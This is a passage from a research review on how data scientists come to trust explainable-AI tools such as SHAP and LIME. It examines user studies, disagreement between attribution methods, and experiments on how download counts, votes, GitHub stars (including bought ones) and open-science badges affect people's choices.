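That comparison depends heavily on the scoring, because Baghele counted it as disuse when people noticed something odd but did not pursue it. One GAM user wondered whether the features "TotalTrades" and "NumTotalTrades" were the same, which they were, but then interpreted them as different. This user accepted the plots despite a justified suspicion, which could equally count as over-trust. The sessions lasted about an hour, so some participants might have followed up their suspicions with more time.

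Baghele identified confusing plots, suspicions about the data or model, and intuition from earlier work as the main influences on trust. Four participants struggled to read the plots, including one who could not tell what a score meant or whether the software had rescaled it. Four wanted to ask business colleagues whether the results made sense, and four wanted evidence beyond the explanation, such as correlations between features.

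Most of these influences are better grounds for trust or doubt than popularity. A colleague who knows how borrowers behave can judge whether a sudden jump in the plotted curve is believable. Intuition is less reliable because it can lead people to approve a false pattern that matches their expectations. Baghele inferred all these influences from what people said, without varying any of them, so the thesis cannot show how much each one changed anyone's trust.

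### Experience does not always make people sceptical

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without a background in AI three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for its actions in words, another described the actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers. Each number was a learned estimate of how useful an action would be, and the robot took the action with the highest number. Viewers could therefore see which action scored highest but not why.

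Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and people with an AI background were more prone to do so. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same comparison, suggests that the groups had different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical reasoning, even when they could not fully make sense of them. The others took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Technical training can thus make people more responsive to a cue of authority if they learned to respect that cue in their training.

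Other studies disagree about the effect of experience, partly because they measure different kinds of it:

- Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I’m Me*, had 149 people predict eight incomes, first alone and then with a model and its SHAP plots. The model was wrong about four of the eight. Experience with machine learning had little straightforward effect on how people used this help, though the study admitted only people who had passed a short test of the subject.
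- *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) found that novices rated explanations more favourably than experts did, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.082).
- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested written explanations of plots, produced by a language model. These raised trust more among people who often used AI, while previous use of explanation tools pointed the other way.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) gives the best support for expert judgement, because its participants made loan decisions with a good system and a bad one. Having an explanation influenced novices most, while experts calibrated their trust across the two systems. Experts could judge these systems over 15 decisions each, so the result may not carry over to someone looking at a single SHAP plot. Participants trusted interactive explanations most, with an average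 rating of 4.22, compared with 2.98 for no explanation.

### Interactive tools did not help

Kaur and colleagues hoped that interactivity would also make people think harder. In their 2024 experiment, two of the five groups used interactive tools instead of fixed plots. One group used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, built on the same GAM that another group saw in fixed plots. The other used Google's What-If Tool, built on the same model and SHAP explanations as the SHAP group's plots. These tools let people filter the data, or edit a person's details and watch the prediction change. Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered a prediction that users of the interactive tools would spend longer on the questions and answer them more accurately.

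| | No explanation tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Neither prediction came true. People using the interactive tools worked harder and took more than twice as many hints as those with fixed plots, but they were no more accurate and spent no longer on the questions. One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed an improvement of nine or ten points over fixed plots, though probably not one large enough to match the group with no explanation tool. Both interactive tools were feature-heavy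 dashboards, so a simpler interactive display might do better.

The 17% loss of accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and it matches the gap between the control group and all four tool groups combined. In relative terms, people with tools were over a quarter less accurate than the control group.

Many of their mistakes came from reading a faithful plot too quickly. One question asked participants to work out the model's hidden prediction for a person from the contributions shown, which required adding them all up. A tempting mistake was to infer a low income from a single large negative bar, the model's starting value. People who found their setup easier to use also reported less effort and took fewer hints, so a pleasant tool may encourage this kind of quick reading.

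Differences in the tasks may explain why these results seem inconsistent with the Titanic study, where novices relied on SHAP and scored about 80%. The 2024 data contained planted faults, and the questions included wrong answers designed to mislead hasty readers. The control group, which did best, read documentation and wrote its own code far more than the other groups, much as Naqvi and colleagues' experts did. Since experience alone helped little in 2024, the advantage may come from these checks, which novices can also do.

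## Choosing between explanations that disagree (2022)

One way to check an explanation is to run a second tool on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

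When explanations disagree, people must decide which to believe, and they may go by the tool's reputation. Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods disagree, then showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews.

### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction. They looked instead at whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. (The sign shows whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.) Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The two simplest compare the top *k* features of explanations *a* and *b*:

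$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k} \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(f) = r_b(f)\}|}{k}$$

Here *T* is the set of top features in an explanation and *r(f)* is the rank of feature *f*. Suppose that two methods explain why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend:

| Rank | Explanation *a* | Explanation *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences | Prior offences |
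| 2 | Age | Length of stay in jail |
| 3 | Race | Age |

The lists share prior offences and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only prior offences has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Age gets no credit, even though its two ranks differ by only one place. The version that Krishna and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 includes a softer measure, in which a shared feature loses 1/*k* of a point for each place by which its two ranks differ. With *k* = 3, age gets 2/3 of a point, and agreement rises to (1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56.

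These scores mean little without knowing what chance would produce. With seven features, two random lists of three have an average feature agreement of 0.43 and an average rank agreement of 0.14, so the lists above agree somewhat more than random ones. But Krishna and colleagues' main results for data of this kind use the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The researchers treat anything below 0.75 as a real disagreement, a threshold barely above that random average.

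Other results show more clearly that the methods can conflict. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. With news articles, where the features are words, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. With photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a feature agreement of 0.95), but two other methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

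### Why correct explanations can disagree

Two of the six methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP. The other four use the model's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a feature changes. The plain gradient method plots that rate. Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, SmoothGrad averages it over points close to the input, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

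A made-up model shows how these calculations can conflict without any of them being wrong. Its risk score falls by 0.02 for each year of a defendant's age and rises by 0.10 for each prior offence. One defendant is 25 and has four prior offences, while the average defendant is 35 and has three.

| Method | Age | Prior offences | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.02 | +0.10 | Prior offences |
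| Gradient times Input | −0.50 | +0.40 | Age |
| SHAP | +0.20 | +0.10 | Age |

Gradient times Input gives age a negative value because each of the 25 years lowers the score. SHAP gives it a positive value because the defendant is ten years younger than average, which raises the score compared with the average defendant's. The plain gradient ranks prior offences first, but only because age is measured in years. If age were measured in decades, its gradient would be −0.20 and age would rank first.

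*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point in general terms.

That 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods proposes confirming first that two methods explain the same output, then comparing their reference points, and then measuring each one's approximation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model instead of a weakness.

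Agreement between explanations can also mislead. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' tests, but SmoothGrad is an average of the gradient at nearby points, so their agreement adds little independent support.

### Which explanations people chose

The 25 participants were 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers from industry. They saw explanations of a neural network trained on data about COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The network used seven features, including age, race and number of prior offences, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a person as high or low risk.

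Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. The two charts in each pair explained the same prediction, and each was labeled with the name of its method. Participants said how much the two charts agreed. Unless they answered "completely agree", they then chose which chart they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and explained why.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and Gradient times Input in 7.0%. Based on the paper's other percentages, these are probably 28 of the 42 disagreements that involved KernelSHAP and 3 of the 43 that involved Gradient times Input. The gap is large, but the answers are not independent because each person gave up to five. Across all methods, people answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Some wanted to see the defendant's details or ask an expert, and others found neither chart convincing.

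Not all of these disagreements were serious. In 28% of their responses, participants said the charts mostly agreed, but the researchers still asked them to choose. It is also unclear how the researchers picked the examples. According to the main text of the published version, they chose examples with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would make the two charts as similar as possible.

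### The reasons they gave

Krishna and colleagues found three common reasons for preferring an explanation:

- The method had better theory behind it or a more recent paper (33%).
- The explanation fitted the participant's intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were better suited to data in tables (23%).

The reasons varied by method.

| Method chosen | Most common reasons |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Better for tables (36%), more familiar (25%), better algorithm overall (14%) |
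| LIME | Better for tables (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | The chart itself (58%), newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated Gradients | Better paper (86%) |

More than half of the reasons concerned the method's theory or its suitability for tables. People had to know which method drew which chart to give these reasons, so the names mattered. But people can recognize from a name both how a method works and how popular it is, and these reasons don't show how much each influenced them.

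The researchers' introduction may have influenced some of the participants' answers. It described Integrated Gradients as a modification of the gradient method that satisfies two axioms, and KernelSHAP as a combination of LIME and Shapley values. It described the plain gradient method only as "the gradient of the model at the input". A participant who knew nothing else could reasonably have concluded that the first two were more sophisticated.

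Popularity came up less directly. One participant preferred KernelSHAP because it was "more commonly used" for tabular data, which the researchers counted as a reason about tabular data. The participant may have meant that KernelSHAP works well on such data, or may simply have been following what others use. Data scientists do have a good reason to use SHAP and LIME on tabular data, because models built from decision trees are common there and gradient methods don't work on them. That reason did not apply to this model, which was a neural network and therefore had gradients.

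Familiarity accounted for about seven of the 28 choices of KernelSHAP. If those seven answers had been "it depends", people would still have chosen KernelSHAP in half of the disagreements that involved it. Participants also knew other kinds of methods. Of the 19 who described their everyday work, 14 used SHAP, 14 used LIME and 13 used a gradient-based method. But many of them worked with images, so they may have been less used to seeing gradient-based explanations of tabular data.

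Participants from industry chose KernelSHAP more often than academics did (80% against 60%). They also cited theory more often (42% against 25%) and intuition less often (26% against 40%). For suitability to tables, Krishna and colleagues report 26% for industry, 7.5% for academics and 23% overall. These figures are harder to accept, because the overall figure would be about 17% if both groups gave similar numbers of answers.

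Krishna and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the names by hiding them from some participants and switching them between charts for others. Switching the names would have shown whether people chose the KernelSHAP chart for its name or its content. They did neither, so the 66.7% combines the effects of the name, the description and the chart.

### Was SHAP a sensible choice?

Preferring SHAP may have been sound here. Seven features form only 128 possible sets, few enough to evaluate every one. Krishna and colleagues used 2,000 samples per explanation, so sampling error should have been negligible, unlike in a model with hundreds of features.

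The gradient methods were also poorly suited to some of the data. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a feature, but sex, race and type of charge are categories, which cannot change slightly. Gradient times Input also gives zero credit to any feature coded as zero. If the data uses 0 for men and 1 for women, for instance, the method will never give a man's sex any credit, even if sex strongly affects the model's prediction.

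Correlated features such as age and prior offences can still distort SHAP's values. The researchers did not measure which chart in each pair was more faithful, so their study cannot show whether people chose well. They warn in their abstract that practitioners "may be relying on misleading explanations". This is possible, but a preference for one method over another is not evidence of it.

Even accurate intuitions about why people reoffend would not tell a participant what the network relied on, because it learned to imitate COMPAS ratings. One participant noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could indicate biased data. If such a chart was right, anyone who rejected it as implausible would miss the bias.

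A logistic regression was an alternative to all of these methods, because people can read its coefficients directly. It also predicted the ratings slightly better than the network did (75% correct against 73%).

### What the 86% figure means

Krishna and colleagues write that 86% of participants in the user study used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements or were unsure how to resolve them. This figure is based on 12 of 14 people, although the study had 25 participants. Of the other 11, five had never used explanation methods in their work, one declined to answer, and five said that they did not come across disagreements, though three of those five had not paid much attention to the matter.

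Of the 14 people who came across disagreements, seven used rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two used a measure of faithfulness. That means 12 of the 14 had no systematic method, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%.

The rules of thumb also differed in quality. One participant wrote, "I favor LIME and SHAP because there is well documented packages on GitHub". Good documentation helps people use a tool correctly, but it can't show which of two conflicting explanations is right. Another participant relied partly on results in research papers, which is closer to evidence about accuracy. Krishna and colleagues classified both answers as arbitrary decisions.

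### Later evidence on how people choose tools

A more recent survey asked about popularity directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people who had used explanation methods why they had picked the one in a recent project. About 71% of them worked in academia. They could select several reasons:

| Reason | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
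| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 23.5% | 8 |

This is better evidence that people knowingly take popularity into account than a few remarks are. Far fewer of Krishna and colleagues' participants mentioned popularity when they had to explain their choices in their own words, which also shows how much the form of a question matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that ease of use and community norms guide adoption more than rigour does. But only six more people selected popularity than rigorous research, and some may have selected both. Himabindu Lakkaraju worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent.

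Many respondents had few other grounds for choosing between explanations. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, popularity had not led everyone to the same tool. Respondents who used feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LIME, named 16 different techniques.

The usual tool also depends on the setting. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, Tjaden (2025) had 124 students write explanations for a model that detects eye disease from photographs. For individual predictions, 85% used LIME or Anchor, both of which highlighted parts of the image, and only 19% used tools such as SHAP to show the importance of age and gender. The explanations often appeared meaningless to their intended audience. Tjaden suggests that developers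 may choose familiar methods over better ones, but acknowledges that the students may simply have used methods they had encountered before. The experiment varied the written policy students had to follow, not the tools available to them.

People can also use a popular tool without trusting it much. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists who work with models of text. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods, with eight and seven users, but 11 of the 15 specialists said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Some had trouble comparing explanations from different methods because there were no agreed benchmarks, and some found certain methods hard to use because the software was poorly maintained. A specialist may therefore pick SHAP because it runs reliably and colleagues recognise it, but still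 doubt its plots.

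## Download counts, votes and stars: experiments on popularity

Nearly half of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said they had picked an explanation method partly because it was popular. To find out how much popularity really changes people's choices, researchers have to set it themselves. They have done so with songs, comments, films and software packages, but apparently never with an explanation tool.

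### Download counts in an artificial music market

Music Lab is the best-known of these experiments. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song by its title and the band's name, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

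The researchers randomly chose which visitors would see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. They split those who saw the counts among eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world.

Visitors who saw no download counts chose independently, so Salganik and colleagues treat a song's share of their downloads as its quality, meaning how much this audience liked it. Outside the laboratory, a song has only one history, so nobody can tell whether a hit would still have been a hit if its release were repeated. The eight worlds show how differently the same song can do when its early downloads differ by chance.

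The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |m_i - m_j|}{2S \sum_k m_k}$$

Here *m* is a song's share of downloads and *S* is the number of songs. *G* is 0 when all songs have equal shares, and 0.2 when three songs have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. The researchers split the visitors who saw no counts into two random halves and compared them.

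| | Inequality without counts | Inequality with counts | Unpredictability without counts | Unpredictability with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: songs in a grid, in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2: songs in a column, most downloaded first if counts shown | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

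The second experiment exaggerates the effect of the counts alone, because it also put the most downloaded songs at the top of the page. People click on whatever is at the top, even when the order is random. The first experiment isolates the counts better, and its effects were smaller.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let real download counts build up, then inverted them for some later visitors, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real as people acted on it. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but visitors who saw false counts downloaded fewer songs overall.

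In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and argue that download counts changed which songs people played but not what they thought of them. In their model, a song's count and position on the screen affect whether someone plays it, but the chance that a listener then downloads it is fixed. Simulations of this model came close to the real results. For the second experiment, they gave an inequality of 0.52, compared with the actual 0.51.

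This evidence is indirect. Krumme and colleagues also show that songs people played often were no more likely than others to be downloaded once played. But these visitors saw no download counts, so the result can't show whether a count would have changed a listener's opinion.

### A random first vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a real news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. According to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, the researchers gave 4,049 comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote as soon as they appeared, regardless of content. They left the rest alone for comparison.

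The first person to read a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely than usual to vote it up, MIT News reported, and such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. A single arbitrary vote thus had a lasting effect, but both increases are small in absolute terms. UPI (2013) reports more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings, so about 3% of views led to a vote and the average comment received about three votes. The 32% increase is therefore probably about one percentage point, and the 25% increase in the final score is less than one vote.

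Down-votes had a different result. Some readers followed a planted down-vote with their own, while others corrected it by voting the comment up. Taylor (2013), summarizing the research in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that these reactions cancelled out in the long run. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to vote generously.

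Taylor also reports that the planted votes changed people's opinions. The votes changed how often the same groups of users voted up, and the researchers found little sign that up-votes had raised scores simply by attracting voters who like everything. This is more worrying than the Music Lab result as Krumme and colleagues interpret it, because these readers could see the comment and judge it for themselves.

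Up-votes had this effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The experiment averaged fewer than 600 planted up-votes per topic across at least seven topics, so it could have missed smaller effects in some of them.

False popularity may not last when people have other information. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, 2016) describes an experiment in which a telecommunications company randomly reordered the films on its "most popular" menu. Misplaced films returned to their proper positions fairly quickly, perhaps because customers had already heard about them elsewhere.

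### What a GitHub star tells a developer

SHAP, LIME and InterpretML are Python packages whose developers publish the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Any GitHub user can give a project a star, and the project's page shows the total.

In 2017, Borges and Valente emailed people who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects, and 791 replied (*What's in a GitHub Star?*, 2018). Asked whether they considered stars before using or contributing to a project, 73% of the 777 who answered said yes. The figure may be somewhat high, since everyone surveyed had recently starred a project. About a quarter of those who said yes described stars as a strong influence, and slightly more said they also looked at other factors, such as documentation and recent activity.

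When Borges and Valente asked people why they had starred a particular project, only 37% said they had used it. About half said they liked it, and about half wanted to be able to find it again, including one who had not yet tried it (people could give several reasons). One respondent nevertheless thought the number of stars "tells about project quality". The source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer once gained 19,270 stars in two weeks, presumably from people who did not intend to run it.

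Projects with more stars tend to be more active. Among the 5,000 projects, stars had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of copies other developers made, 0.50 with the number of contributors and 0.44 with the number of recorded changes to the code. These correlations might be higher if the sample included less popular projects. A project with many contributors has more people who might notice a mistake, so stars are some evidence that somebody maintains the code.

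Download counts, votes and stars are much weaker evidence that the code is right. Borges and Valente warn that choosing projects by stars may favour good marketing over good engineering. None of the measures in their study shows whether a package computes what it should, let alone whether its approximations suit a particular model.

### Bought stars

Stars are also for sale, at $0.10 to $2 each. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that gave a single star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a month of each other. These suspicious patterns accounted for 6.0 million of 326 million stars, about 1.8%.

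The trade in fake stars grew sharply in 2024. That July, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. He et al. can't prove that any particular star was bought, but 90% of the projects they identified as running campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with 50 or more stars. Their method ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, so it misses small purchases.

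How much bought popularity weakens popularity as a cue depends partly on how often the tools that buy it are faithful. In the invented example used earlier to explain cue validity, 60% of popular tools and 40% of unpopular ones are faithful. If one in six apparently popular tools bought its popularity, and these tools are faithful only as often as unpopular ones, the share of faithful tools among those that look popular falls from 60% to about 57%. If none of them is faithful, it falls to 50%.

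The loss is probably smaller for someone choosing an explanation package. Most of the suspected projects seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and 84% were active for less than ten days. Only 229 of the 18,617 were linked to packages in public registries, from which developers install code, and 36 of those were AI projects.

A new tool with a few hundred stars deserves the most suspicion. The packages linked to fake-star campaigns had a median of 380 stars, which would cost $38 at the cheapest rate. Bought stars are a much less likely explanation for the popularity of SHAP, which data scientists also report using in their work. For tools like SHAP, stars are weak evidence mainly because real ones may come from people who have never used the tool.

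Bought stars did not attract much real attention either. He et al. found that a 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association turned slightly negative. The study was observational, and people who buy stars may also run their projects badly, which would put off real users.

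### Giving stars and downloads to random packages

In an experiment reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages from April 2023 to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of these packages. Compared with the packages left alone, the median number of stars rose by 19 in the group without bought stars and by 69 in the group with them.

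Downloads did not detectably increase in either group over the following months, and neither did other developers' activity on the projects. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also used packages that few people had heard of, and stars can influence only those who visit a project's page.

In a second experiment, on 23,916 packages, Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded 4,814 of them 100 times each. They found no further rise in downloads. For the typical package, they could have detected an increase of just one or two downloads. Their estimate for average downloads was far less precise because a few packages have enormous numbers, so they could have missed an increase in the average of up to about 80%.

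Few people may have noticed the extra downloads, because the Python registry records downloads in a public database but does not display them on a package's page. Shen and Sood are also inconsistent about the size of the change. They first say that the extra downloads raised the median from about 20 to 100, but later give the baseline median as 23,900. With that baseline, 100 more downloads would hardly be noticeable. The later figure may be a mistake, since it is close to the number of packages in the study.

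Shen and Sood suggest that developers give less weight to popularity than music listeners do because a bad package can break their software, so they have reason to check it. They cite the lack of herding on IT comments in the 2013 experiment as support. But comments on "fun" and general news showed no herding either, and neither topic requires technical skill. Shen and Sood also suggest that developers discount stars because they know stars can be bought. If so, honest projects get less credit than they deserve.

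Even if Shen and Sood are right about packages in general, explanation tools may be an exception. Developers soon notice if a package crashes, but one that draws unfaithful plots runs as smoothly as one that draws faithful plots. Caring about quality therefore doesn't help developers who can't check whether a plot is faithful.

Both experiments took place in 2023. Coding agents now also choose and install packages, often with little human oversight. Shen and Sood propose testing whether stars and download counts influence these agents more than they influence people.

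### Labelling an AI system's output as popular

No published experiment seems to label an explanation tool as popular or unpopular while keeping its explanations the same. The closest test is *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people on answers from AI search engines. It gave one group AI-generated answers without any label and another group answers with a percentage of "users who found this helpful". In the basic version, it drew this number at random from between 65% and 95%, so the percentage contained no information about the answer.

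Positive feedback increased trust in the answers, and negative feedback reduced it. Participants had been warned at the start that they might see fictitious information, which could have made the effect smaller than in ordinary use.

However, the label was more informative than a download count. It stated that most users had been satisfied with this particular answer, whereas a download count shows only that many people obtained a tool. A data scientist could reasonably give the label more weight, so the result doesn't show that calling SHAP popular would raise trust in a SHAP plot by a similar amount.

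In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) asked participants to solve mazes and let them pay for help from an algorithm that participants knew was imperfect. The researchers varied what they told participants about the algorithm. A direct test of popularity could use a similar design, charging people to use a tool and showing them all the same plots while varying only the download count beside them.

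### From liking a song to believing an explanation

The finding that popularity affects what people try is the easiest to apply to explanation tools. If a well-known tool appears first in tutorials and search results, more data scientists will try it, and their use will make it better known. The Music Lab results also suggest that chance helps determine which of several decent tools becomes the standard. SHAP's lead in popularity may therefore exaggerate any difference in quality between it and its rivals.

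The effect of popularity after someone tries the tool is less clear. Listeners can mostly judge a song by playing it, since they only need to decide whether they like it, and this is probably why the best songs recovered from false download counts. A data scientist can't tell whether a SHAP plot is faithful by looking at it, so a mistaken reputation could last longer. This is an inference from how the tasks differ, and no one has tested it.

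The music experiments also measured quality only by what people chose when they could not see each other's choices, whereas an explanation can be wrong even if everyone likes it. The experiments on votes, stars and downloads did not record whether the comments were true or the packages worked.

Experiments show that other people's choices can affect people's answers to factual questions as well as their tastes. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* cites many studies in which people followed a seemingly bad choice, going back to Solomon Asch's work in 1951. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines, and some gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. But they had to answer in front of the others, and some went along to avoid standing out. A data scientist reading a download count alone has no such reason to conform, so Asch's result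 may overstate the effect of a download count.

Popularity is also a property of the whole tool, so a star count might help a user choose between SHAP and an unknown package, but it can't help them judge whether a particular SHAP plot is good.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) describes a study in which seeing other users' outcomes and feedback helped people calibrate their trust in an AI system. For an explanation tool, the equivalent might be a note from a colleague saying that SHAP gave strange values on this dataset until they removed a duplicate column. Such a note would be more useful for judging the plot than a higher star count.

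## Open code and open-science badges: does availability raise trust?

Anyone can read and run the code of SHAP, LIME or InterpretML, however many stars each has. One SHAP user in the 2020 study took public release as a sign of quality. That could mean that anyone can inspect the code, that many people have inspected it, or that someone respectable released it.

Only inspection is direct evidence of quality. To use invented numbers, suppose a public package has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, and each qualified reader has an independent 5% chance of finding it if it exists. If nobody has read the code, the absence of complaints is not evidence of quality, and the chance of a fault stays at 50%. If ten qualified readers have found nothing, the chance falls to 37%, and after fifty it falls to 7%, although the package is equally public in all three cases.

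*State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), Open Government Partnership's review of research on government algorithms, warns that only people with some expertise can work with published source code. Even they cannot evaluate a system's effects without full documentation, and many models will not run without their data. A user of an explanation package seldom knows how many qualified people have read its code, since stars show interest and sometimes use, but not whether anyone has read the code.

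A respected organisation's name is indirect evidence, because the organisation has a reputation to lose and probably reviewed the code before releasing it. But it is also vouching for its own product. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about labels that certify AI systems, participants disagreed about whether companies, academia, open-source tools or governments were good authorities. The most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, though participants also welcomed open-source access to the labelling frameworks.

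### Badges on a journal article

Psychologists have mostly used scientific articles to test whether openness raises trust. An open-science badge is a small symbol on an article whose authors have shared, for example, their data or analysis code. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) reports three experiments on these badges, with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public.

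*(Re)Building Trust?* (2020) sets out the design of the first experiment. Participants read the title page of an invented study in one of these versions:

- Three badges showed that the scientists had shared their data, analysis script and materials.
- Three badges showed that they had not.
- The page had no badges and gave no information about sharing.

Speech bubbles explained the badges. Each participant saw two of the three versions, chosen at random, and rated the scientists' trustworthiness, including their integrity.

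Schneider, Merk and Rosman (2020) reported the results for the student teachers in a conference poster. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were 56 times more likely if trust rose at both steps, from "not shared" to no badges and from no badges to "shared", than if it rose only at the first. This is strong evidence that the badges had some effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, and the poster gives no Cohen's d. The researchers had planned the sample to detect small to medium effects.

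The later experiment with the public only partly supports the poster's headline that badges foster lay people's trust in scientists. People trusted scientists less when badges showed that they had not shared their work, but the evidence did not support the claim that awarded badges raised trust compared with a page without badges. The second comparison matters most in practice, because journals normally print badges only for authors who have shared something. Among students and social scientists, awarded badges did raise trust.

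The design may also have made the badges unusually influential. Participants saw two versions of the same page, so the badges were the obvious difference, and speech bubbles explained what the badges meant. Someone who installs a Python package gets no such prompt. The quality of the invented study also stayed the same, so the experiments can't show whether badges make people overlook weak research.

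Participants also rated scientists, not findings or code. Willingness to share data is reasonable evidence of honesty, because a dishonest researcher risks exposure by sharing data. But a data scientist can believe that SHAP's developers are honest and still doubt a SHAP plot.

### People say openness matters, but experiments are mixed

In surveys, most people say that openness affects their trust. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 people in Germany for *Open Science and public trust in science*. According to a summary by ZBW, a German research library, in *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, 74% said they trusted findings more when the underlying data were public. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports that 68% of 1,253 US adults surveyed in 2019 said it mattered whether scientists were transparent and made their data and methods available,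 compared with 55% who said the same of publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

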